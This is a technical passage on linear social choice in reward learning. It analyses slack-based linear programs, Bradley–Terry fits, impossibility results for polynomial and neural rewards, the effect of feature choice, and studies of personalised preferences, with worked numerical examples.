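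More data can't make up for a restrictive $\mathcal{C}$. In the example with three prompts and two length features, no linear reward has an agreement rate above 5/9, or about 56 per cent, while following the majority on each prompt gives 67 per cent. But if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible pattern of answers to infinitely many prompts, V is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The winners on the sampled prompts alone can't be used to predict the winner on a new one. Voting on predicted preferences avoids this problem because each voter's model predicts that voter's answers to new prompts, but each model needs enough data of its own.

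Qiu's version of PO also allows for links between prompts. It compares only permitted results that differ on a single prompt, and the method must not choose the one that everyone considers worse on that prompt. With a finite list of prompts, this can constrain a linear reward, because two parameter vectors on opposite sides of a boundary may give different results on just one prompt. If the difference vectors come arbitrarily close to every direction, any two linear rewards that disagree on one prompt disagree on infinitely many, so the axiom no longer restricts the choice between them.

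The guarantee depends on the sampled prompts having the same distribution as the prompts the developer cares about, and users may ask about things that were rare in the training data. Even when the distributions match, a high agreement rate can hide complete failure on an uncommon kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred asks for legal advice, reversing every unanimous preference on those prompts lowers the overall rate by only one percentage point.

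## Measuring how far preferences are from linear

Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward. Without that assumption, their search rule, LCPO, may have no ranking to return. Hollender and Kraiczy make the same assumption to prove their guarantee for balanced data.

Ordinary preferences can violate the linearity assumption. In the earlier example with candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, suppose the single feature is the length of a response. If everyone prefers the medium response to the long one and the long one to the short one, no linear reward fits both preferences. Linearity always depends on the chosen features, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out, so the same voters' preferences could be linear in a different embedding.

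LCPO doesn't need the full linearity assumption, because one linear voter is enough for it to return a ranking. But it is hard to verify that even one voter is linear. A few answers can refute linearity when there are few features, as with length, although Nasipuri and colleagues say it can't be tested without complete rankings. With 768 features in general position, though, their results imply that a person's answers can't contradict linearity unless they contain a cycle or cover at least 770 responses.

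### Adding slack to each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and measure what the axioms cost without it. They give each candidate c its own correction $\varepsilon_c$, called slack, so that its reward becomes

$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(c) = \langle\theta, x_c\rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

With enough slack, any ranking is possible, even with θ = 0. The researchers therefore look for the smallest total slack, adding up absolute values, with which the reward satisfies PO and the majority constraints. Let P be the set of required pairs. Their main program, LP2, is

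$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \langle\theta, x_a-x_b\rangle + \varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b \ge \eta && \text{for every } (a,b)\in P,\\
& -1\le\theta_j\le 1 && \text{for every feature } j.
\end{aligned}$$

The margin η is the lead the preferred candidate must have. Without limits on the weights, θ could meet a margin, however large, just by growing.

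In the length example, LP2 sets θ = η/2 and gives slack of 3η/2 to the medium response alone. The rewards are then 0 for the short response, η for the long one and 2η for the medium one, which is the order the voters want. Without the slack, the medium response's reward would be η/2, below the long one's.

### Choosing the required pairs

P should contain all the unanimous pairs and as many other majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can satisfy them all, even with slack.

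When majority preferences contain a cycle, the simplest response is to drop every majority constraint that isn't unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues show that this is too drastic. In their example, candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the feature values 0, 1, 2 and 1.5, and three voters rank them 4123, 4231 and 3124. Candidate 4 beats every rival, but the other three form a cycle and no pair is unanimous. No constraints remain, so θ = 1 satisfies the program with no slack and puts candidate 3 first.

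LP2 drops fewer pairs. It orders the candidates by how many majority votes they lose, starting with the fewest, and drops only the preferences that go against this order. Candidate 4 comes first with no losses, and the others have two each. If we break the tie in the order 1, 2, 3, LP2 drops only the preference for 3 over 1.

The reward with slack always preserves a unanimous preference, as Copeland's rule does in an ordinary election, because the candidate that everyone prefers has fewer losses and comes earlier. A candidate that beats all its rivals also keeps all its victories, so it ranks first even if the rest form cycles. The reward with slack therefore satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency. LP2 is also a single program, whereas LCPO may need many.

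The argument about losses uses complete rankings, so Nasipuri and colleagues go a little too far when they claim that these guarantees need no assumption about how the comparisons were collected. If different people judge different pairs, a might beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each unanimously. Adding the three constraints then gives 0 ≥ 3η, which no amount of slack can fix.

### What remains when the slack is removed

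Slack is defined only for the listed candidates. A new response has a feature vector but no $\varepsilon_c$, so a developer can score it only with θ. LP2 guarantees the axioms only for the reward with slack, so they may fail for the linear reward that the developer deploys.

The election with three voters and seven candidates, where the majority favourite a\* can't win, shows the difference. LP2 has to rank a\* first, and does so with θ = (2.5η, 1.5η, 0.5η) and a slack of 2.375η on a\*. Without the slack, a\* has a reward of 1.125η and comes third, behind $c_1^+$ and $c_2^+$. The linear part therefore reverses two majority preferences, whereas LCPO's ranking reverses only one.

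In Nasipuri and colleagues' own example, the linear part does much worse. There is one feature, and a single voter ranks four candidates $c_3 \succ c_2 \succ c_4 \succ c_1$. With η = 1, LP2 returns θ ≈ −0.0161 and a total slack of about 3.03:

| Candidate | Feature | Linear reward | Slack | Reward with slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_3$ | −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| $c_2$ | −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
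| $c_4$ | 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| $c_1$ | −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

The last column has the voter's order, with gaps of exactly 1. The linear column ranks the voter's worst candidate first and reverses four of the six pairs. Any positive θ would reverse only two, both involving $c_4$. The solution to LP2 has a negative θ because $c_4$ lies so far from the others that a small negative weight is enough to produce the whole required gap between $c_2$ and $c_4$.

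Keeping the slack in a lookup table wouldn't solve the problem, because a new response almost identical to $c_1$ would have no slack. It would score about 0.048 and come second, while $c_1$ would come last.

### Penalising errors of the linear part

To get a better θ, Nasipuri and colleagues add a second term to the objective, which counts the required pairs on which the linear part falls short of the margin. A parameter λ sets the price of each such pair. With a large enough λ, the program first minimises this count and only then the slack. But the count can take only whole values, which makes the program hard to solve, so they replace it with the size of each shortfall. The result, LP3, is a linear program that minimises

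$$\sum_c|\varepsilon_c| + \lambda\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\max\big(0,\ \eta-\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle\big)$$

under the same constraints as LP2. At λ = 0 it is LP2.

The replacement changes the answer in the four-candidate example. Nasipuri and colleagues report that LP3 with λ = 30 returns θ = 0.0158, with a slack of 4.95 and only two reversed pairs. But this solution doesn't minimise LP3 as they define it. The shortfalls add up to about 6.89 at that θ and about 5.10 at LP2's θ, which also needs less slack. LP2's solution therefore has a lower objective for every λ, so LP3 returns it too, with all four errors. The version that counts pairs would switch to a positive θ only once λ exceeds about 30.5. Minimising a sum of shortfalls, like minimising other convex penalties, can lead to several small errors in order to avoid one large one.

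The second term of LP3 is a majority-based loss of the kind Ge and colleagues studied, with a hinge penalty. They proved that no rule using only majority directions can satisfy PO, and their theorem therefore applies to the linear part of both LP2 and LP3, as long as the programs break ties consistently.

### How much slack the axioms can require

With θ = 0, slack has to produce the whole ranking. The cheapest way is to space the candidates η apart around zero. Four candidates then get 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, for a total of 4η, and m candidates need $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. LP2 never needs more than this. For LP3, Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the total is at most

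$$\min\Big\{\eta\Big\lfloor\frac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor+\lambda\eta|P|,\ \ \big(\eta+\Delta\sqrt d\big)\Big\lfloor\frac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor\Big\},$$

where Δ is the length of the longest difference vector in P. The first bound comes from comparing the optimum with θ = 0, where every required pair falls short by η. The second holds because no permitted θ can get a pair wrong by more than $\Delta\sqrt d$, so spacing the candidates $\eta+\Delta\sqrt d$ apart is always enough. Raising λ can therefore increase the slack only up to a limit.

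They also construct profiles that force a total slack of at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. All the voters submit the same ranking, and the candidates lie so close together that no permitted θ gives any candidate a lead of more than η/2 over another. The voters' preferences can still be perfectly linear. For example, if the candidates lie on a tiny semicircle and everyone ranks them from right to left, the parameter vector (1, 0) produces that ranking. The slack is large only because the margin is large compared with the distances between candidates.

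### What slack says about linearity

Nonzero slack therefore doesn't prove that preferences are non-linear. Nasipuri and colleagues define κ as the largest margin that a linear reward with weights between −1 and 1 can give to all the required pairs at once. If the pairs are linearly realizable, κ is positive, and the slack is zero exactly when η is at most κ. In Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example, with candidates at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), κ is about 0.0098. With η = 1, LP2 has a total slack of 1 even though the voter's preferences are linear, and it returns θ = (1, 1), which ties two candidates that the voter distinguishes.

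The limits on the weights cause these false alarms. Without them, realizable pairs would never need slack, because θ could grow to meet any margin. To prove that pairs aren't realizable, one needs the certificate described earlier, a feature-balanced flow. The flow also gives a lower bound on the slack. Multiplying each constraint by the flow on that pair and adding them up cancels the features, which leaves

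$$\sum_c|\varepsilon_c| \ \ge\ \eta\cdot\frac{\text{total flow over all pairs}}{\text{largest net flow of any candidate}}.$$

In the length example, the balanced flow given earlier has a total of 3 and a largest net flow of 2, so the slack is at least 1.5η, which is exactly what LP2 uses.

A small total slack doesn't prove that preferences are nearly linear either. Halving η, θ and every $\varepsilon_c$ turns a solution for one margin into a solution for half that margin, so the total slack can be made arbitrarily small. The bound that Nasipuri and colleagues emphasise, that the total stays below a constant when η is at most of the order of 1/m², follows from the choice of η and holds for any preferences. The ratio of total slack to η is more informative because, as η shrinks, it settles at a fixed value that is zero exactly when the required pairs are linearly realizable. This value is 1.5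 in the length example and 2.375 in the seven-candidate election.

Even this ratio describes the collective requirements rather than the individual voters. All three voters in the seven-candidate election are linear, but their majority ranking isn't. Conversely, if two voters rank the short response first, the medium second and the long third, and a third voter prefers the medium one to both others, the majority's ranking is linear and needs no slack, although the third voter isn't linear. To learn about the voters, one can run the program on the unanimous pairs alone. A linear voter's θ satisfies all the unanimous pairs, so if these pairs need slack at every margin, no voter is linear.

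### Experiments on synthetic rankings

In the main synthetic experiment, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 25 random features for each of 50 candidates and ranked the candidates by a random linear reward. They then sampled eleven voters' rankings scattered around this one from a Mallows model, varying its dispersion parameter from 0 to 1, and repeated this with 20 random seeds. For each method, they counted the required pairs that θ reversed, without using any slack. LP3 reversed the fewest pairs. A linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed many more than either program, and the gap grew as the voters' rankings became more dispersed. With six candidates and five features, LP2 and LP3 reversed none, as the theory predicts when there are at most d + 1 candidates.

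In a separate test with 25 candidates and 10 features, the total shortfall fell steadily as λ rose from 0 to 200. The number of reversed pairs also fell overall, but not at every step, because LP3 doesn't minimise that number directly.

### Experiments on deliberation data

The real data are the Habermas Machine elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Each election has five voters and four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of the 2,710 elections at a time, for a total of 2,000 statements, and computed 768 features from each statement and its question together. They compared statements only within the same question and set η to 0.00001. The table gives average percentages of reversed pairs.

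| Method | All required pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Total slack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP2 | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.00207 | 309 s |
| LP3 | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.00249 | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | – | 2,979 s |

LP3 thus reversed about 92 per cent fewer pairs than Bradley–Terry. Its advantage over LP2 is small compared with the variation between samples, which had a standard deviation of about one percentage point for both methods. The differences on unanimous pairs are also small in absolute number. About a quarter of the roughly 3,000 pairs were unanimous, so LP3 reversed about three of them and Bradley–Terry about seventeen.

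The comparison favours the linear programs in two ways. They are designed to satisfy the same pairs that the researchers then count, whereas Bradley–Terry gives little weight to a three-to-two majority. All the methods also kept each weight between −1 and 1, which restricts Bradley–Terry more because it fits a three-to-two split best with a lead of ln(3/2), about 0.41, while the programs need a lead of only 0.00001.

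Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they had used to fit θ, so the results don't test how well any of the methods ranks unseen responses. A developer could test this by fitting θ to some of the questions and counting reversals on the others.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the participants' preferences are linear. With 768 features, any ranking of four statements is linear unless their positions are special, so each election fits the model on its own. The only restriction is that one θ must fit all 500 elections, and that restriction is weak. Cover's coin-flip rule extends to separate questions. Each question with four statements adds three coins, whose chances of landing tails are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and a typical set of random rankings is feasible if the expected number of tails stays below the number of features. Each question adds about 1.9 expected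 tails, so 768 features can reproduce about half of all possible sets of rankings on 400 questions. With 500 questions, a perfect fit to random rankings is very unlikely, but a fit with few errors would probably be possible even if the rankings had no linear structure.

Results with fewer features are consistent with this. The researchers used principal component analysis to compress the embeddings of the 500 questions, and the fits became much worse:

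| Features | All pairs, LP3 | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, LP3 | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

Compression also discards information about the statements, so the loss of fitting capacity may not explain the whole decline.

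Bradley–Terry did better than LP3 on unanimous pairs at every compressed size. LP3 penalizes overruling five voters the same as overruling three out of five, so when it can't satisfy every pair, it may violate a unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow majorities. Bradley–Terry counts individual votes, so a unanimous pair, at five votes to none, has more weight than a three-to-two majority. A developer who cares more about PO than about majorities could penalize shortfalls on unanimous pairs more heavily, and the problem would still be a linear program.

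## Richer reward models and the choice of features

Slack lets a reward satisfy the axioms on the listed candidates but doesn't provide scores for new ones. A nonlinear reward function can score both listed and new candidates, so the violations described so far might occur only because linear rewards are too rigid. Hollender and Kraiczy tested this idea by keeping the voters linear and letting the reward be a polynomial or a small neural network. They proved that for every fixed model size, there is an election in which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference.

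### Polynomial rewards

A quadratic reward on two features x and y adds squares and a product to the linear terms:

$$r(x,y)=s_1x+s_2y+s_3x^2+s_4xy+s_5y^2.$$

A quadratic reward is enough to correct the result in the earlier four-candidate election, where the linear Bradley–Terry fit put c above c′ although every voter preferred c′. The quadratic has five coefficients and only three reward differences to match, so it can give the four candidates any rewards. The best fit gives a about 1.51, b and c′ about 1.14 each, and c zero. Pareto optimality (PO) now holds for these four candidates. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) still fails, because b and c′ tie although two of the three voters prefer b.

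Hollender and Kraiczy show that no fixed polynomial degree is enough for every election. Their theorem covers any strictly convex penalty that is bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry penalty. Their counterexample has two voters at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). For polynomials of degree at most k, it uses k(k + 1) + 2 candidates, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10.

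1. Put two candidates, $c_0$ and $c_1$, at the origin. The voters will split two to one on every pair except these two. If each position could have any reward, there would be a unique best set of rewards, rising from 0 at the origin to the last candidate.
2. Place every other candidate where the reward −x − y equals its best reward. This fixes each candidate only to a line, which leaves room to arrange them on k further parallel lines, with k + 1 candidates on each. Along the list x rises and y falls, as the ballots require.
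3. Suppose another polynomial of degree at most k also gives all the best rewards. Its difference from −x − y is zero at k + 1 points on each of the k lines, and so on the whole of each line. The difference must then be a constant times the product of the k line equations. That product isn't zero at the origin, where the difference is, so the constant is zero. The best fit is therefore −x − y and nothing else.
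4. Move $c_0$ to (δ, δ) for a tiny δ. All three voters now prefer it to $c_1$. By continuity the best fit barely changes, so it gives $c_0$ a reward of about −2δ and ranks it below $c_1$.

The linear reward fitted in step 3 reverses every unanimous preference in the plane. The other comparisons don't reveal this, because in each of them one feature rises while the other falls. PMC also fails, because the two voters at (1, 0) form a majority and the fitted reward doesn't produce their ranking.

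A polynomial reward is also a linear reward on a longer list of features, in which each square and product is a separate feature. Going from degree one to degree two turns 768 features into 296,064. So the theorem also applies to a developer who keeps the reward linear and adds these features.

Enlarging the reward class can help in a given election, as the four-candidate election shows, but for any fixed class that the theorem covers, there is a larger election in which that class fails. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise the result by saying that enlarging the class doesn't help.

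### Neural networks

The second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of w units, which compute

$$f(x,y)=\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{w}\alpha_i\max(0,\;a_ix+b_iy+\eta_i).$$

Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is zero on one side of a line and linear on the other. A network of width w therefore has a reward surface made of flat pieces that meet along at most w creases. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every w ≥ 2, there is a finite W such that PO can fail when all parameters lie between −W and W.

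The proof again uses enough candidates to determine the reward, then uses a near-duplicate to expose it. It starts from a reference network with w parallel creases, whose slope along (1, 1) gets steeper by a factor of M at each crease. The lines of any network of width w divide the plane into at most q = 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 regions, so the proof places 3q candidates in each sloping strip of the reference network. For each strip, any other network that fits equally well then has at least three of the strip's candidates on one of its flat pieces. Three points that aren't on a line determine a plane, so the two networks have the same slope there.

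The competing network must therefore reproduce w different slopes with only w units. For a suitable M, this uses every unit and forces all the creases to be parallel, so no crease can bend the surface near the duplicate. The duplicate is displaced from the original by δ(1, 2), so both of its features are higher and all the voters prefer it, but its reward is 3δ lower. The construction needs 27 candidates for a network of width 2 and 1,683 for one of width 10.

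The continuity step needs the bound on the parameters. For polynomials, the loss is convex in the coefficients, so a best fit inside a bounded region is the best fit everywhere. A network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and a network with unbounded weights might separate the near-duplicates with a very steep slope. The proof works for any W large enough to allow the reference network, although δ may have to shrink as W grows. The theorem is stated only for PO, but the same election also violates PMC, again because two of the three voters share a complete linear ranking.

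Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen embeddings, and to transformers of any fixed architecture, with suitable parameter bounds. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Even if it is true, it may not describe a typical training run, because the theorems are about a fixed model and an election chosen to be large enough to determine that model's reward. But a reward model with billions of weights can probably give the responses in its training set almost any scores.

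### What a free fit leaves undecided

If a model can score every listed candidate freely and the comparisons are complete, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks candidates by Borda count and satisfies PO on the list. PMC is also achievable. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a method by Xiao and colleagues that reproduces Copeland's rule by weighting the Bradley–Terry loss according to majorities. But the method relies on unrestricted rewards.

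Such a fit doesn't determine the rewards of new candidates. In the four-candidate election, infinitely many quadratics give the listed candidates their best rewards. All three voters would prefer a new candidate at (−1, 0.5) to c, but for any real number, some best-fitting quadratic gives the new candidate that reward. These quadratics all fit the votes equally well, so which one is chosen depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large coefficients. The fit is also very steep. With ε = 0.01, c′ and c are only 0.011 apart, but their rewards differ by 1.14.

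Overfitting also lowers held-out accuracy on real data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared two methods of fitting rewards to the same 4,096 features, one of which penalised large weights. That method matched fewer of the training comparisons than the other (72.5 per cent against 99.5 per cent) but more of the held-out ones (67 per cent against 61 per cent).

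### Splitting the loss between features and disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a formal account of what a richer embedding changes. Their reward is any function of the embedding φ, linear or not, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Let p(a, b) be the average probability, over annotators, of preferring a to b. Let $p_\varphi(a,b)$ be the average of p over all pairs that φ can't tell apart from (a, b). The amount by which a reward's loss exceeds the lowest conceivable loss is then exactly

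$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p\,\|\,p_\varphi\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_\varphi\,\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\big],$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second probability predicts the first. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people distinguish. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when no single reward can reproduce the remaining probabilities.

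Their example has three responses in a cycle, with two thirds of choices favouring $y_1$ over $y_2$, $y_2$ over $y_3$, and $y_3$ over $y_1$. For a reward to match all three, its differences would have to be ln 2 each and add up to 3 ln 2 around the cycle, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. One embedding separates all three responses, and a coarser one merges $y_1$ with $y_3$. If pairs are drawn uniformly, the best rewards have these losses:

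| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| merges $y_1$ and $y_3$ | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| separates all three | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The finer embedding moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total. More generally, if a finer embedding contains all the information in a coarser one, the best achievable total can't rise, because a reward on the finer embedding doesn't have to depend on the extra detail. Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, in synthetic data and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The decomposition alone doesn't produce such a minimum, so it must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting.

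They also say in their abstract that a richer embedding increases the agreement cost, but they prove only that a lower bound on the cost doesn't fall. The cost itself can fall, for example when all annotators follow one Bradley–Terry reward. A fully detailed embedding then has no agreement cost, while a coarser one usually has some, because averages of logistic probabilities needn't fit any single reward.

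Merging responses doesn't fix the axiom violations either. If an embedding gave c′ and c the same features, their comparison would drop out of the fit and the model would have to tie them, even though every voter prefers the same one.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the embedding and the reward together finds a good compromise. In their model, each round makes high-reward responses more common and then refits both. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from round to round, and that the process can settle only when the reward is constant on the data. The second result depends on the update having no penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. Developers usually add this penalty, and with it the process can settle while the reward still ranks responses.

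### Who chooses the features

A developer determines the features by choosing a pre-trained model and the layer to read them from, and the model's training data determine what those features represent. Annotators can only influence the weights on distinctions the embedding makes, so the developer has something like a committee chair's power to set the agenda.

The same problem arises in teaching robots. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite list of features as a truncation of the infinite collection needed to express every reward, so the choice of features limits what a robot can learn from a person. A developer can accommodate a non-linear preference by adding features, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* suggests, but has to know which ones to add.

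If a value that voters care about is missing, the fit uses whatever correlates with it. Suppose the embedding records length but not accuracy. Each voter's reward changes by −0.2 for every extra 100 words and by +1 for each unit of accuracy. In the training pairs, an extra 100 words goes with half a unit of accuracy on average. For small reward differences, the least-squares approximation from the earlier analysis of training data gives length a weight of

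$$-0.2 + 0.5\times 1 = 0.3$$

per 100 words. Everyone dislikes length for its own sake, but the fitted reward favours it. A language model trained to maximise this reward can then write longer answers that are no more accurate, which every voter would consider worse. More comparisons of the same kind won't correct the weight, because it predicts those comparisons as well as length alone can.

Omitting a feature that voters care about can also make linear voters look non-linear. In the earlier length example, the voters' preferences can't be linear in length alone, but they may be linear in length and accuracy together.

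### Changing the coordinates

Even when two embeddings contain the same information, some results depend on which of them a developer uses. Suppose we replace each feature vector x with Bx, where B is an invertible matrix. A reward with parameter vector θ on the old features is the same as one with $B^{-\top}\theta$ on the new ones, because

$$\langle B^{-\top}\theta,\,Bx\rangle=\langle\theta,x\rangle.$$

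The voters' vectors change to match, so every reward stays the same. This preserves anything that depends only on rewards, but generally not what depends on lengths or angles.

| Property or method | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Which rankings are feasible | yes |
| Whether PO or PMC holds, on the list or over the whole space | yes |
| The ranking returned by LCPO | yes |
| A loss-based fit with no limit or penalty on the weights | yes |
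| A fit that limits or penalises the weights | no |
| Scaling difference vectors to length 1 | no |
| Uniform coverage of directions | no |

The change of features doesn't affect the loss-based fit, because the penalties depend only on reward differences. If θ minimises the loss on the old features, $B^{-\top}\theta$ minimises it on the new ones and gives every candidate the same reward, including candidates not yet seen. If several θ fit equally well, $B^{-\top}$ maps the whole set of minimisers to the new set, but a tie-breaking rule such as choosing the shortest vector may select a different reward function after the change.

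Stretching a feature doesn't preserve uniform coverage, because it changes which sets of directions count as uniform. If directions are uniformly distributed in the plane, for example, half of them lie within 45 degrees of the first axis, but tripling the first feature raises that share to about 80 per cent.

The scaling of the features affects how much each voter counts. If two voters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and comparisons are uniform in the original features, the Bradley–Terry fit points along (1, 1). If the developer triples the first feature and collects comparisons uniformly in the new features, the fit points along (1, 1) in those features, which is (3, 1) in the original ones. The first voter's feature now has three times the weight of the second's, although neither voter's preferences have changed. Both fits satisfy PO, since Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee for balanced data applies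 in either coordinate system.

### Predicting individual people

Several recent methods assume that each person's preferences are linear in the same features, but whether this is true is an empirical question. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to produce a shared set of features from many raters' comparisons. They then keep the features fixed and learn only a weight vector for each new person.

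In the main experiment, this method predicted about 70 per cent of new users' choices after seeing ten comparisons from each user. The users were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and chose the response with the higher total score. Because these preferences were linear by construction, the result shows that the method can learn linear preferences from few examples but doesn't test whether people have them.

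The comparison methods are more informative about the choice of features. Barreto and colleagues took features from a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters and fitted personal weights to them. The predictions were no better than with one reward for everyone, apparently because the features didn't capture what the users disagreed about. A second experiment used eight or ten existing reward models in place of users. The learned features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but each of those reward models already averages many people's preferences.

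In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) build each person's reward as a weighted average of a few shared rewards, which can be linear functions of a frozen embedding. They reported that it made better predictions for new users than earlier methods did. Eldagla and colleagues write, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a bug in the released data preparation had affected those accuracies. In their closest replication, on the Community Alignment dataset, LoRe did about 3 percentage points worse than the unpersonalised reward model it started from.

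Eldagla and colleagues' method splits each person's parameter vector into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, both linear in the embedding. On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 per cent. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On this dataset and on PRISM, which has feedback from people in 75 countries, a person's fitted direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's did.

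The method can find personal directions when they exist. With simulated users who had known linear preferences, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When the researchers added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM embeddings, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 54 to 83 per cent. But both tests build the personal preference into the embedding, so they can't show whether the embedding records what real people disagree about. The PRISM embedding came from a reward model with a single score for everyone, the kind of source that failed in Barreto and colleagues' simulation.

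The null result therefore has several possible explanations. The annotators may differ too little, relative to the noise in their answers, for the differences to show. They may also differ in ways that are missing from the embedding or not linear in it. In the first case, a single Bradley–Terry reward is a reasonable model of these data, and conflicts between annotators matter little. In the other cases, the annotators are not the linear voters that the theory assumes.

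PRISM is poorly suited to telling these apart. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that its collection method prevents overlap between users and prompts, so two people's answers may differ because they judged different texts. Prediction is also hard with a much more flexible model. *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts reward models to individual raters, starts from a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on pooled PRISM comparisons. That model was 64 per cent accurate on people it hadn't been trained on, about three points better than a version with half a billion parameters.

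### Concepts as directions

Treating written principles as linear voters relies on the Linear Representation Hypothesis, which Hollender and Kraiczy assume but don't test. Eldagla and colleagues cite two findings in its favour. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and found that many directions correspond to a recognisable concept. Chen and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activity between responses written with and without a character trait, and found that adding the resulting vector steered a model's behaviour.

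In linear social choice, a principle can act as a linear voter only if its direction correctly ranks existing responses by how well they satisfy the principle. A direction that makes a model more harmless when added to its activity doesn't necessarily rank responses by how harmless they are.

Eldagla and colleagues also compared the population's shared reward direction with directions for eleven named concepts, which they derived from contrasting texts written by a language model. They found that the concept directions depended on which model had written the texts, and the resulting shifts were larger than the alignments they were trying to measure. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so an alignment can be statistically significant and still be very small. Cosines also change when the features are stretched,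 even though every ranking stays the same.

When a developer uses principles as voters, "harmlessness" may therefore be a slightly different voter depending on the method used to estimate its direction. With only a few principles, a small error in estimating any one direction tilts the cone of acceptable rewards, so a reward that satisfies PO for one set of estimates will almost certainly violate it somewhere for another. The practical test is to measure how often the reward reverses comparisons on which all the principles agree when applied directly to the texts.

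## Few comparisons per person and the loss of welfare

Most of the rules described so far need a complete ballot from each voter, or enough answers to reconstruct one, but preference datasets often contain only one anonymous comparison per person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* works out what can be learned about the electorate from such data.

Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) concern only how voters rank candidates, so a rule can satisfy both and still choose a candidate that gives voters far less total utility than another would. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study how large that loss can be.

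### One comparison per voter

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* treats the electorate as an unknown distribution of parameter vectors θ on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The developer draws voters at random and asks each one to compare two responses. The developer can choose any direction for the difference vector q, and the voter says yes if ⟨θ, q⟩ ≥ 0.

The paper summarises the distribution by its moments. The first moment is the average voter $\bar\theta$, and the average utility of a candidate x is $\langle\bar\theta,x\rangle$. The second moment is the matrix $M_2$ of averages of $\theta_i\theta_j$. Together with the first moment, it gives the variance of voters' utilities for x, which is $x^{\top}M_2x-\langle\bar\theta,x\rangle^2$. In general, the kth moment contains the averages of all products of k coordinates of θ.

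One comparison per voter is enough to find $\bar\theta$. As in the earlier analysis of balanced data, the directions that a voter accepts average to a multiple of θ if q is uniformly distributed. When a "no" counts as zero, that multiple is $c_d$, about $1/\sqrt{2\pi d}$ for everyone. With T voters, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{c_d\,T}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{voter } i \text{ says yes}} q_i.$$

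The estimate lies within ε of $\bar\theta$ with probability at least 1 − δ if T is of the order of $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$. A developer who then picks the candidate with the highest estimated average utility loses at most 2εB in average utility, where B is the length of the longest feature vector.

With 768 features, reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes about 240,000 voters, or half as many if each "no" counts as a "yes" to the opposite direction. Comparing a few given candidates takes fewer voters. For a candidate of length 1, 10,000 voters are enough to estimate the average utility with a typical error of about 0.02, regardless of the number of features, although with 768 features the utilities themselves are often below 0.04.

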